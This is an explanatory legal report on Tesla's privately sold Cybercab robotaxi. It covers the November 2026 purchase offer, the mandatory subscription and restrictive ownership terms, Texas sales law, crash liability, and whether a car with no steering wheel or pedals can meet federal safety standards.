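# Privately Owned Tesla Cybercabs: Federal Safety Standards, Texas Law and Crash Liability

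## The car, the November 2026 offer, and which government regulates what

The Tesla Cybercab is a two-seat electric car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Software does all the driving. Tesla designed it as a taxi and began using it in its own ride-hailing service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. On 13 November, the company invited selected customers to buy one for personal use, which excludes carrying people or goods for a business.

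Private sales make the car legally interesting. When Tesla runs a Cybercab in its own fleet, it has built the car, owns and operates it, and supplies the software that drives it. After a private sale, someone else owns the car but has no means of steering or braking, and Tesla's software still drives it. American road law mostly assumes that a car's owner, or someone the owner lends it to, is at the wheel. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* described the planned sales as the first to the public of any self-driving vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals.

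### The car and its first months in service

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* lists two seats and none of the usual manual driving controls. The car also lacks side mirrors, according to Consumer Guide, and rearview mirrors, which current federal rules require, according to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. It relies on cameras to sense the road, while its main competitors, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, also use radar and lidar, a laser-based sensor, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026).

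Passengers can press a stop button, which, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026), makes the car pull over as soon as it can do so safely and connects them to Tesla's support staff. The software still chooses when and where to stop, so pressing the button is closer to asking a taxi driver to stop than to stepping on a brake.

Xinhua reported that on the evening before the launch, Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs. Customers who ordered a ride got either a Cybercab or a Model Y, Tesla's ordinary small SUV, depending on availability and the number of passengers. Three months later, Tesla put the number of Cybercabs in Texas at more than 1,000. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), which relayed that figure, cautions that it is Tesla's own and unaudited.

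By early December, Tesla's robotaxi service, which also uses Model Ys, covered eight cities in Texas and Florida. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business daily's account of Tesla's shareholder meeting, reports that Cybercabs were running in Austin and Dallas and were due to start in Miami that month. The service area also matters to private buyers, because Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, said in November that a customer's Cybercab would drive itself in the same places as the company's robotaxis.

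### Orders, sales and deliveries

When Musk unveiled the Cybercab prototype in October 2024, he told the audience that they would be able to buy one, that he expected it to cost under $30,000, and that it would arrive "before 2027". Fortune (2024) also reported his caveat that he tends to be "a little optimistic with time frames".

Private customers could not order a Cybercab for most of 2026. At the September launch, Tesla let prospective commercial buyers apply for the car but gave them no price or delivery date. In October, Lars Moravy, the vice president of vehicle engineering, told investors that Tesla was "trying to get to customers by the end of this year". In the same answer, quoted in Hogan's *'End Of The Year'*, he said that every car then coming off the Texas line was going into Tesla's own fleet. Musk added on the call that the Cybercab would primarily be a transport service,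 and that people would be more likely to want to own Tesla's other models. Tesla called the first customer deliveries "small", and Potter described them as a pilot to study how ownership works once the cars leave the company's direct control.

Tesla's offer of 13 November priced the car at $29,990 plus $299 a month for what Tesla calls the Autonomy Subscription, according to *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use*, a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026). The car may not operate without that subscription. *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026) reported that an order also required a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and that the ordering page showed deliveries targeted for Austin in December. Because the price includes the first month of the subscription, a buyer pays $33,279 over the first year, before tax, insurance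 and electricity, and $3,588 in each year after that if the fee stays the same. The purchase agreement sets many other conditions on how the owner may use the car.

News coverage of the offer often confused orders, sales and deliveries, which have different legal effects. A customer who places an order has asked for a car and paid a deposit. A sale makes that customer the owner, and a delivery gives the customer the car. The best-known order came from Marques Brownlee, a YouTube technology reviewer. *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet* (Malik, 2026) reports that he had bet he would shave his head if Tesla delivered a $30,000 Cybercab in 2026, and that he ordered one after Musk called him a chicken. His order did not settle the bet, which depended on delivery.

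No private buyer appears to have taken delivery by 4 December 2026. At the shareholder meeting the day before, Musk said Tesla would make its first sales, of "a few" Cybercabs, in December and sell more widely in 2027. Lellouche (2026), in *« Je déteste perdre des paris »*, reported that Musk admitted the December date was partly about winning the bet.

Musk also gave shareholders a technical reason for the slow start. Tesla had not finished the software an owner needs to use the car and "not have it get stuck somewhere and be unable to rescue it". He expected to have it ready within "a week or two". Tesla's staff remotely move stuck cars in the company fleet. A private owner has no steering wheel, so until the software arrives, even a delivered car would depend on Tesla whenever it stopped in the wrong place. Tesla has missed enough of its dates that the December target is somewhat doubtful,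 although delivering a handful of cars is a modest goal.

### What "Level 4" means

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is engaged. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which owners of Tesla's other models can subscribe to, is only driver assistance. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready to intervene, and that person is still the driver. The Cybercab has no functional driver's seat, and a passenger can intervene only by pressing the stop button.

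Engineers grade automation on a scale from 0 to 5, which the standards body SAE International maintains. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems*, guidance from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (the US agency that sets and enforces vehicle safety standards), reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. The differences between those levels concern when a human has to help:

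- At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be available to take over when it asks.
- At Level 4 the system needs no human driver, but it works only within set places and conditions. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* speaks of "limited service areas".
- At Level 5 the system needs no human driver on any road or in any conditions.

The limits on a Level 4 system are called its operational design domain. The National Academies define this as the conditions engineers designed the system for, including geography, weather and other surroundings, time of day and road type. Consumer Guide describes the Cybercab as a Level 4 vehicle, which fits Tesla's plan to confine owners' cars to its robotaxi areas. No American agency assigns the level. It reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so "Level 4" on its own is not evidence that the system does it safely.

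Strictly speaking, the automation level applies to a feature of the car, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out. The paper classifies vehicles separately by whether people can drive them. Waymo's robotaxis are also Level 4, but they have steering wheels, so a person can drive one away if the system can't continue. The owner of such a car could still drive it outside its service area, but a Cybercab's owner would have no way to do so. If Tesla shrank the area or switched the system off, the owner could not use the car at all.

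### Federal law for the car, state law for the road

In the United States, federal law governs how manufacturers design and build cars. The states register vehicles, license human drivers, write the traffic rules, set insurance requirements and provide the law under which injured people claim compensation.

Federal regulation of vehicle safety is based on chapter 301 of title 49 of the United States Code, called the Safety Act here. Under it, NHTSA issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), numbered rules on such things as brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection. The Safety Act forbids a manufacturer to sell a new vehicle, or offer one for sale, unless it meets every standard that applies to it. Tesla's invitation of 13 November therefore had to comply with federal law even though no one had yet taken delivery.

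None of the FMVSS tests how well an automated driving system drives. NHTSA's main guidance on the subject lists twelve safety elements for developers to consider, and compliance is voluntary. The agency can also order a recall if it finds that a vehicle has a defect, including one in its software, that poses an unreasonable safety risk, even if the vehicle meets every standard. Federal oversight of how well a Cybercab drives therefore happens mostly after the cars are on the road.

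Where a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) is in force, a state may not impose a different standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. Texas could not, for example, write its own brake standard for new passenger cars. Where no federal standard exists, states have more freedom to regulate, and several have set rules on who may run driverless cars on their roads and on what terms. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) are meant to give state officials a common starting point.

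Injury claims also stay with the states. The Safety Act expressly provides that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law, the law courts have built up case by case. A person hurt by a car that met every FMVSS can ordinarily still sue its maker, although compliance helps the maker's defense. There are exceptions, such as *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the US Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the federal rule of the time had deliberately left manufacturers a choice of restraints.

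### Certification without prior approval

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet all applicable FMVSS, without needing NHTSA's approval before sale. They record this self-certification on a permanent label fixed to each vehicle. Each standard describes the test that NHTSA will use to check compliance, but the manufacturer may instead rely on simulation or engineering analysis, provided that it takes reasonable care and has no reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. NHTSA checks afterwards by buying and testing some vehicles and by questioning manufacturers. If it finds a noncompliance, meaning a failure to meet an applicable standard, the manufacturer normally has to recall the cars.

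In the European Union, a carmaker must get type approval from a national authority before it can sell cars of that type. It submits documents and sample vehicles for testing, and after approval it attests that each car it builds matches the approved type. In the United States, Tesla has sold supervised driver assistance for years on its own certification of the cars, but Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that EU member states expected to take up approval of the supervised system at a committee meeting on 15 December 2026.

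Self-certification gets new designs onto the road faster, but it lets the company with the most to gain make the first judgment on any doubtful point. Conventional cars raise few such points, but the Cybercab raises a large one, because a manufacturer certifies only to the standards that apply and several standards concern equipment the Cybercab does not have. Tesla decided which standards applied, and NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into that decision. The label on a Cybercab reflects Tesla's conclusion, not a finding by NHTSA.

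### Three questions for an owner in Austin

Whether someone in Austin can buy and use a Cybercab depends on federal law, Texas law and the purchase agreement. The federal safety standards (FMVSS) determine whether Tesla may sell the car. Tesla says the car meets them, and NHTSA is examining that claim. Texas law determines whether the owner may use the car in the state, and a state can restrict driverless operation on its roads even if the car has a valid federal certification. The purchase agreement adds its own limits, which bind the owner even where Texas law would allow more.

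Who pays if the car crashes is mainly a question of Texas injury and insurance law. Whether the car met federal standards and whether the owner was using it lawfully will influence the answer but not decide it. A lawfully sold and lawfully used car can still injure someone through a defect, and a Texas court would then have to decide how much responsibility, if any, belongs to an owner who could not have steered or braked.

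## The purchase agreement: what the buyer may do and what Tesla controls

The Cybercab has no public order page, as TechRadar's *You can now buy your own Tesla Cybercab* notes, so people outside the invited group know the contract mainly through journalists. Muller (2026) gives the best account, in *Tesla's Cybercab*, because she worked from the initial sales agreements, which Axios had obtained. Much of the other coverage draws on the order page, the subscription terms and posts by Tesla and Musk.

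### What the subscription pays for

For $299 a month, the owner gets automated driving, connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, which by Muller's account includes tires and windshield replacements. TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026) also includes maintenance, along with towing. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026) lists driving, connectivity, remote support and roadside assistance, but not maintenance. Muller's list is the most reliable because she had the agreements, and EconoTimes doesn't really contradict it, since it doesn't list maintenance among the things owners must pay for themselves either. None of these reports includes crash repairs in the plan, and such repairs are not routine maintenance in the ordinary sense.

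The owner pays the purchase taxes and covers registration, parking, charging, cleaning and the insurance that Tesla requires. TechSpot put the cost of the car and five years of subscription at about $47,600 before taxes, charging and insurance. The subscription makes up more than a third of that.

Musk called the $299 monthly fee "too high" and suggested about $115, based on what owners of other Teslas pay for Full Self-Driving ($99) and connectivity. That would save a Cybercab owner $2,208 a year, but Tesla has not lowered the fee. EconoTimes found the order page still showing $299 after his remark, and *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move* (Landymore, 2026) gave the same figure on 7 December. Musk's comparison also leaves out the maintenance included in the Cybercab plan. A Model Y owner who pays $99 for Full Self-Driving buys tires separately, so $115 for the whole Cybercab plan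 would be a considerably better deal.

Tesla can also raise the price with only 30 days' notice, according to TechSpot, and it treats owners who keep using the service after a rule change as having agreed to it. An owner who cancels, or whom Tesla cuts off, gets no refund for the rest of the month. Such terms are common in software subscriptions, which customers can usually cancel with little loss. Owners of other Teslas can still drive their cars without Full Self-Driving, but a Cybercab owner who refuses a price increase cannot use the car and needs Tesla's consent to sell it.

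### Where the car may go

Owners may use the car only inside areas that Tesla has enabled, and Tesla can change those areas. In *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, Potter lists the supported cities as Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. He adds that the zones may cover less of each city than Tesla's marketing maps suggest. The car may be unable to drive between two supported cities, such as Austin and San Antonio. Muller reports that the agreements restrict road trips or require Tesla's approval for them.

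According to EconoTimes, the map for private owners may also differ from the robotaxi map, so the contract does not commit Tesla to the matching areas that Elluswamy described. An owner who moved to Denver for a job would have a car that could not drive near home.

### Lending, paid work and modifications

Owners generally may not lend the car unless they ride along, though Tesla can approve exceptions through its app. The car has two seats, so an owner who rides along can take only one other person. Muller asks whether an owner could send the car to fetch a spouse or a teenager, which seems possible only if Tesla allows it.

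Owners also need Tesla's authorization to carry passengers or make deliveries for money, whether on Tesla's Robotaxi Network or on another company's platform. At the 2024 unveiling, Musk described a car that would earn money on Tesla's network while its owner slept or worked. TechSpot reports that Elluswamy has since suggested customers' cars could join in the second quarter of 2027. Until then, owners cannot earn back the monthly fee. Texas's law on driverless vehicles also distinguishes between personal and commercial use.

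Schock (2026), in *Cybercab kaufen*, reports that only Tesla or an authorized provider may wrap the car, tint its windows or change its wheels. This is weaker evidence than Muller's because the article is an AI-assisted German summary of Klender's (2026) *Tesla Cybercab ownership will come with plenty of strings attached*. Tesla may have a safety reason for part of the rule, since a film covering a camera would affect how the car drives.

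### Resale and remote disabling

An owner may not sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission. Muller reports a contractual penalty of at least $50,000 for anyone who does, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. According to Schock, Tesla may also buy the car back at a market value Tesla determines.

Tesla used a similar clause for its Cybertruck pickup. In the version that Teslarati reproduced, an owner could resell the truck to someone else only if Tesla declined to buy it and then consented in writing. Tesla could claim $50,000 or the sale proceeds, whichever was greater, and could ask a court to block the transfer. This makes Schock's report of a buy-back right more believable, though the Cybercab's wording may differ.

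The $50,000 penalty exceeds the Cybercab's $29,990 price. No court has ruled on the clause, but a court might not enforce it. Nearly every state, including Texas, has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on the sale of goods. Under section 2-718, a contract may fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm, and an unreasonably large sum is void as a penalty. Tesla could argue that it needs to know who has each car during a pilot, and that the harm from losing track of one is hard to estimate. But a resold Cybercab would still need a Tesla subscription and would still drive only inside Tesla's map, so one sale seems unlikely to cost the company $50,000.

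Tesla might never have to sue. If it disables a car after an unauthorized sale, the new owner has a car that can't move, and the new owner or the seller has to start any legal dispute.

According to Potter, Tesla can also suspend automated driving if an owner breaks the agreement. Schock mentions a one-week suspension for repeated safety or misuse violations. Tesla's standard contract, the *Motor Vehicle Order Agreement*, allows the company to locate and electronically disable a car after a default, but only after any notice or waiting period the law requires. Muller does not mention whether a Cybercab owner gets any warning.

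### Arbitration, liability and refunds

Muller, Potter and EconoTimes mention no clauses on arbitration, indemnity (a promise by the owner to cover Tesla's losses), limits to Tesla's liability, or refunds if regulators stop the car from operating. The agreement may still contain such clauses. It is unclear whether Tesla has published the full text.

Tesla's standard order agreement indicates what a buyer might expect, although nothing shows that it applies to the Cybercab. In the version Tesla was using in August 2026, disputes between the buyer and Tesla go to a single arbitrator instead of a judge or jury, and the buyer gives up the right to join a class action. Tesla pays the arbitration association's fees, and the buyer may go to small claims court instead of arbitration. A buyer can also opt out of arbitration by sending Tesla a letter within 30 days of signing. If the Cybercab agreement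 has the same deadline, someone who signed on 13 November would have until 13 December, possibly before the car arrived. Arbitration clauses ordinarily bind only the people who agreed to them, so a pedestrian hit by the car could still go to court.

The standard agreement has no indemnity clause, but it excludes incidental, special and consequential damages and caps the buyer's remedy under the agreement at the order fee, the deposit and the transportation fee. If Tesla used the same cap for the Cybercab and regulators then took the car off the road, the contract might entitle its owner to little more than the $1,000 deposit. Warranty and consumer protection law could provide more. Federal recall law also requires a manufacturer to repair or replace a noncompliant car, or refund its price less depreciation, regardless of the contract.

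A customer still waiting for delivery would be slightly better off under the standard terms, because Tesla may cancel an order and refund the fees if it discontinues a product. TechSpot reports that Tesla gives no partial refund of the subscription when it cuts off an owner's access, but it is unclear whether this applies when a regulator forces Tesla to do so.

Under another standard clause, the written agreement replaces earlier oral statements about the car. If the Cybercab contract includes this clause, buyers could do little to enforce what Musk and Elluswamy have said about the fee, the service area or future earnings.

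### How Tesla completes a sale in Texas

Texas does not allow Tesla to sell its cars to the public as a dealer, because section 2301.476 of the Texas Occupations Code bars manufacturers from owning, operating or controlling a dealership, or acting as a dealer. Bills to exempt companies such as Tesla failed in 2013, 2015 and 2017.

The restriction applies to the manufacturer, not its customers. Texans may buy a car in another state and register it at home, and Tesla's Texas business relies on this. Customers order online, Tesla treats the sale as taking place outside Texas, and its staff in Texas hand over the car. For years Tesla called its Texas showrooms "galleries", and staff there could not quote prices or take orders.

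Tesla builds the Cybercab in Austin and plans to deliver the first ones there. The standard order agreement has a clause for cases like this, in which the buyer collects the car in a state where Tesla has no license to sell and the car also comes from such a state. The buyer agrees that the sale takes place and legal title passes in California, once the buyer has made the final payment there and, where applicable, Tesla has approved the purchase from a California location. An Austin buyer could therefore become the owner through a California sale even though the car had never left Texas.

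This is an inference from the standard contract, because the clause does not name Texas and Tesla has not confirmed that it will sell Cybercabs this way. The arrangement could also affect which state's law governs a contract dispute. The standard agreement applies the law of the nearest state where Tesla is licensed to sell, which for an Austin buyer would presumably not be Texas.

### Why control matters when the buyer holds title

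Once the sale is complete, the buyer holds title (legal ownership) and chooses when to travel and where to go within the map. Tesla decides whether the car may drive at all and sets the map's boundaries, and its software does the driving.

The law often ties responsibility to control instead of ownership. The Graves Amendment, a 2005 federal statute, bars states from holding rental companies liable for a customer's crash merely because they own the car. In *Redinger v. Living* (1985), a construction case, the Texas Supreme Court held that a general contractor who keeps control over part of a job must use that control with reasonable care, even when an independent subcontractor does the work.

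Neither rule deals with driverless cars, and no court has applied this reasoning to a privately owned Cybercab. Still, a lawyer for an injured person could use the purchase agreement as evidence of how much control Tesla kept. Carmakers often defend themselves by blaming something that happened after the car left their control, such as poor maintenance, a modification or driver error. But the Cybercab has no driver, Tesla's own plan covers routine maintenance, and Tesla reportedly restricts modifications.

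Tesla could argue that the owner shares responsibility for a crash, because the owner decides when to use the car and has to keep it charged and clean. Cleaning could matter because the car relies on cameras to sense the road. If an owner ignored a warning about a dirty camera and the car then hit someone, Tesla could reasonably say that the owner had contributed to the crash, even though the car has no steering wheel.

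## Tesla's certification of a car without manual controls

The federal brake standard requires a foot control, but Tesla certified the Cybercab, which carries passengers without one. Tesla has not publicly explained how the car complies, so any account of its reasoning must be partly inferred from the law, a few public remarks and NHTSA's questions to the company.

### The sale ban and the certificate

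Section 30112 of the Safety Act forbids selling noncompliant vehicles, offering them for sale or introducing them into interstate commerce. In a notice on certification, NHTSA (2020) treated a vehicle's compliance and its maker's reasonable care in certifying it as separate conditions. A manufacturer that took reasonable care but certified a noncompliant vehicle may avoid civil penalties, but it must still stop selling the vehicle and recall those it has sold.

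The ban covers introducing a vehicle into commerce, so Tesla needed a valid certificate for both the robotaxis it put into service in September and the cars it offered in November. The ban stops applying once someone has bought the vehicle in good faith for use rather than resale, so an owner who later sold a used Cybercab would not violate it, even if the sale breached the purchase agreement.

Section 30115 imposes the duty of reasonable care. How much care is reasonable depends partly on the manufacturer's resources, and Tesla's are large. The car has to meet the standards in force on the date it was made, so a later change in the rules would not make an earlier Cybercab compliant.

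Both sections refer to "applicable" standards, so a carmaker need not certify a sedan to the rules for school buses. It is less clear whether Tesla can also treat a passenger-car rule as inapplicable because the rule presupposes a human driver.

### What Tesla has said in public

Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the Cybercabs to all applicable standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the one-page document that opened the agency's audit. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reported that Tesla also maintains it needs no exemption. An exemption would let Tesla sell up to 2,500 cars a year that do not meet certain standards, but Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs.

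Moravy, Tesla's vehicle engineering chief, told investors that the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the car for years. He called the agency a partner but did not want to say the two were "in lockstep". If he is right, NHTSA knew about the design well before the launch, but it did not necessarily agree with Tesla's reading of the standards. When NHTSA announced the audit, it said it was rewriting several of the standards and that the existing ones "remain in force" until it finished.

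Tesla's leaders seem to have disagreed about the design in late 2025. According to a timeline in Supercar Blondie's *Tesla has major obstacle in its way*, board chair Robyn Denholm said in October that the Cybercab might need a steering wheel and pedals under current rules, and Musk ruled them out in November.

NHTSA has since demanded a sworn explanation, and Tesla has given one. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the public version in full: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

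Journalists have mostly inferred that Tesla considers some standards inapplicable. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) calls this the core of Tesla's likely defense, and Gear Live's *Tesla Said the Cybercab Is Legal. NHTSA Wants to See the Homework* (2026) reads the certification similarly. The inference is reasonable, since Tesla certified only to "applicable" standards and NHTSA is looking into this possibility, but Tesla has not confirmed it.

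Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) gave a different explanation in April, that Tesla had designed the car to meet updated standards that allow for purpose-built autonomous vehicles. This is at best half right, because although NHTSA had updated its crash-protection standards in 2022, the rules on brakes, lights and mirrors were still written for cars with a human driver in April 2026.

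### The letter to Google

NHTSA first faced these questions in November 2015, when Google asked how the FMVSS would apply to a planned car with no steering wheel or pedals, which a computer would always drive. Federal rules define a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and Google's car would have no such person. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat rules about drivers as inapplicable, count the computer as the driver, or count whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver.

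NHTSA (2016) replied that the computer was the driver. If no occupant can drive the car, it reasoned, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" is doing the driving. This interpretation helped Google with rules about what a driver must be able to see or operate, but not with rules that require a particular piece of equipment. NHTSA wrote that it could not use an interpretation to override the clear words of a regulation. It would have to amend the regulation, and in the meantime Google could apply for an exemption.

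In the letter, NHTSA also refused to let Google certify the car to any standard that NHTSA had no way of testing it against. NHTSA withdrew that part of the letter in 2020. Since the early 1970s it had told manufacturers that they did not have to run the official tests themselves, and it concluded that it had departed from this practice in the Google letter without acknowledging the change. A manufacturer may now certify a car that NHTSA cannot test in the usual way if it has taken reasonable care to establish that the car performs as the standard requires.

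The rest of the letter still stands. The 2020 notice did not change the letter's position that the computer is the driver, and it repeated the letter's conclusion about brake pedals. The letter has limits as a precedent because NHTSA confined it to Google's design and reserved the right to change its interpretation, and because an agency's interpretation lacks the force of a regulation. But the letter remains NHTSA's most detailed treatment of how the standards apply to a car like the Cybercab.

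Since 2020, a manufacturer has had to check whether a standard requires a control, such as a brake pedal, or mentions it only in the test instructions. If only the test instructions mention it, the manufacturer can leave it out and prove the car's performance some other way.

### What the individual standards require

No FMVSS expressly requires a steering wheel, as NHTSA told Google. *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (Cannon, 2026) reports the agency's confirmation that none requires an accelerator pedal either. The table lists the main standards that assume a driver.

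| FMVSS | Operative words | What the text requires |
|---|---|---|
| 135, brakes | Brakes "activated by means of a foot control" | A foot control |
| 108, lights | Turn signals "self-canceling by steering wheel rotation" | Automatic cancellation, plus hand or foot controls for the lights |
| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors "of unit magnification" | Mirrors and a rear camera image, but no driving control |
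| 101, controls and displays | Controls "operable by the [belted] driver" | Nothing new; it regulates controls and displays the car has |
| 102, transmission | Gear positions "displayed in view of the driver" | A display, but no driving control |
| 104, wipers | A line through "the driver's designated seating position" | Wipers, but no driving control |
| 114, rollaway | "Service brake to be depressed" before leaving park | An interlock, but no pedal as such |
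| 124, accelerator | "Driver removes the opposing actuating force" | Nothing new; it regulates an accelerator control the car has |
| 126, stability control | "A means to monitor driver steering inputs" | A stability control system, but no steering wheel |

Electronic stability control, required by FMVSS 126, brakes individual wheels to keep a car from spinning or sliding. In the official test, a machine turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern while instruments measure how far the car rotates and moves sideways. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, which alone would have prevented certification under the Google letter. In 2020, NHTSA used this standard to illustrate its changed position, under which a manufacturer may rely on simulation, or on tests that steer the car some other way, if the results show the same level of stability.

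FMVSS 124 guards against stuck accelerators by requiring the throttle to return to idle when the driver lets go of the control or part of the system breaks. In 2016 NHTSA accepted that the computer could be the driver, but wanted to work out what would count as a computer releasing the accelerator control. The standard does not require a pedal, so Tesla still has to show only that the motor cuts power when the computer stops commanding it or a connection fails.

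FMVSS 114 presents a similar problem. It requires a car to stay in park unless the brake is depressed, which reduces the risk of the car rolling away. NHTSA agreed with Google that "depressed" does not necessarily mean by a human foot, but asked for more information about how the computer would apply the brake. Tesla can probably satisfy this rule with software that applies the brakes before shifting out of park.

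FMVSS 101 covers the location and labeling of a car's controls and warning lights, but it does not require a manufacturer to install any controls. Other standards do require some warning lights, including the one for a brake fault. NHTSA was willing to let Google put these where the person in the left front seat could see them.

FMVSS 102 requires a gear display to keep a human driver from choosing the wrong gear. The computer can detect the gear without a display, and in the Google letter NHTSA accepted the computer as the driver for this rule too. But NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) assumes that cars without manual controls would need exemptions from the display rule unless the agency changed it. A manufacturer could avoid the question by showing the gear on a passenger screen.

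FMVSS 104 requires windshield wipers and locates the area they must clean partly by reference to the driver's seat. NHTSA told Google that it could not certify to the provision as written because a computer driver has no seat. The agency also questioned whether a car that no human can drive needs wipers at all. Tesla could argue that the reference line is only a way of measuring, and that a manufacturer may now use another reasonable method. NHTSA has not applied the 2020 notice to this provision, so this argument is less certain than the position on stability control.

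Mirrors are a more serious problem. FMVSS 111 requires every passenger car to have an inside mirror, and an outside one on the driver's side, that show objects at their true size. In 2016 NHTSA accepted that the view to the rear could go to the computer. Its main objection was that it could not test whether the cameras captured as much as a driver would see, and it has since dropped the principle behind that objection. But a camera is still not a mirror, and in 2014 Tesla joined an industry group in petitioning NHTSA to let manufacturers use cameras instead of mirrors, which suggests that Tesla then read the standard as requiring mirrors.

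FMVSS 108 requires turn signals to cancel when the steering wheel rotates back. Google proposed to cancel them according to the position of the steering rack, the mechanism that turns the front wheels, and NHTSA agreed that this matched the rule's intent. But the same provision also requires a "manually operated control" that can cancel the signal, and another provision requires a headlamp switch that works by a movement of "the driver's hand or foot". NHTSA told Google that it could not remove these requirements through interpretation. The Cybercab can fairly easily comply with the automatic cancellation requirement, but it is hard to see how it meets the other two unless Tesla has fitted hand controls that observers have missed.

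Zoox's exemption application fits this division fairly well. Its robotaxi also has no manual controls. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) lists the eight standards from which Zoox sought partial relief, including those on brakes, lights, mirrors and wipers. Zoox did not ask for relief from FMVSS 101, 102, 114, 124 or 126, presumably because it thought it could certify to those as they stood.

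### The argument that driver rules do not apply

Tesla's argument is probably that many of the FMVSS, which were written when every car had a driver, exist to help that driver see, steer and stop. On this reading, such a rule has no purpose in a car without a human driver, so it is not "applicable", and a manufacturer may certify the car without meeting it. Rules that protect people whoever is driving, such as maximum stopping distances, would still apply.

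NHTSA has conceded some of this. In 2016 it wrote that the absence of a human driver might make certain provisions unnecessary, and in its proposal on the gear display it stated outright that the display serves no safety need in a driverless car.

A safety standard can still apply to a vehicle that doesn't need it. The standards specify which vehicles they cover, usually by type and weight. FMVSS 102, for example, covers passenger cars, trucks, buses and multipurpose vehicles. The federal definition of a passenger car depends mainly on whether the vehicle carries ten people or fewer, and it doesn't require a human driver. The Federal Register notice accordingly described Zoox's robotaxi as a passenger car, although nobody can drive it.

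Accepting the argument would also give manufacturers a power that the Safety Act gives to NHTSA. The Act lets NHTSA exempt cars that are as safe as compliant ones, but the agency must invite public comment, make specific findings and limit the number of vehicles. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes this exemption process as the way to sell consumers vehicles that do not meet all applicable standards. If a manufacturer could declare a rule inapplicable whenever the rule had lost its purpose, few makers of driverless cars would need to apply for an exemption.

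NHTSA's 2022 rule on occupant protection is further evidence against Tesla. It amended the crash standards, which cover matters such as airbags, seat belts and steering-column injuries. NHTSA had written the old text on the assumption that one front seat had a steering wheel in front of it. The amended standards define "manually operated driving controls", treat a seat without them as a passenger seat, and expressly exclude vehicles without steering controls from the two steering-column standards. Front-seat occupants of a driverless car must still get the crash protection that passengers get in other cars.

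The 2022 rule gives Tesla a clear way to certify the Cybercab's crash protection without treating one of its two seats as a driver's seat. But it did not change the standards on brakes, lights or mirrors. When NHTSA wanted to exclude cars without steering controls from a standard, it wrote the exclusion into the text, and the brake standard contains no such exclusion.

Tesla could reply that the exclusions only stated the obvious, since a steering-column standard could never have applied to a car without a steering column. That is a fair point about the two steering-column standards, but it doesn't apply to the brake standard, because the Cybercab has brakes and the standard specifies how a person must be able to work them.

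### The brake rule

Paragraph S5.3.1 of FMVSS 135 reads, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." Service brakes are the ones that slow and stop a moving car. The paragraph allows either a hand or a foot control for the parking brake.

Tesla's case is strongest on safety policy. The brake pedal lets a human driver stop the car, and the Cybercab has no human driver. The car's ability to stop quickly protects other people on the road, and the standard covers that separately. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a pedal might do harm, because a passenger could press it by accident or interfere with the software. NHTSA largely agrees, and has proposed to drop the pedal requirement for such cars while keeping the stopping-distance requirements.

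Tesla also has a textual argument. NHTSA has accepted that the driver of such a car is a computer and, for the rule about leaving park, that a computer could "depress" a brake without a foot. Tesla could say that an electronic actuator does for the computer what a pedal does for a person, and that the brake rule should mean the same thing in both cases. It could add that the Safety Act defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for performance, whereas "foot control" describes a design.

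If the dispute reached court, the judge would not automatically have to accept NHTSA's reading. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that courts should defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous. Tesla could argue that the 2016 letter and the 2020 notice are only the agency's opinions.

But this helps Tesla only if the rule has another reasonable meaning, and it is hard to find one. S5.3.1 does not mention a driver, so it makes no difference whether the driver is a person or a computer. An actuator is not a foot control in any ordinary sense. The rule's drafters also allowed a choice of controls for the parking brake, which shows that they knew how to permit alternatives, but they allowed none for the service brakes.

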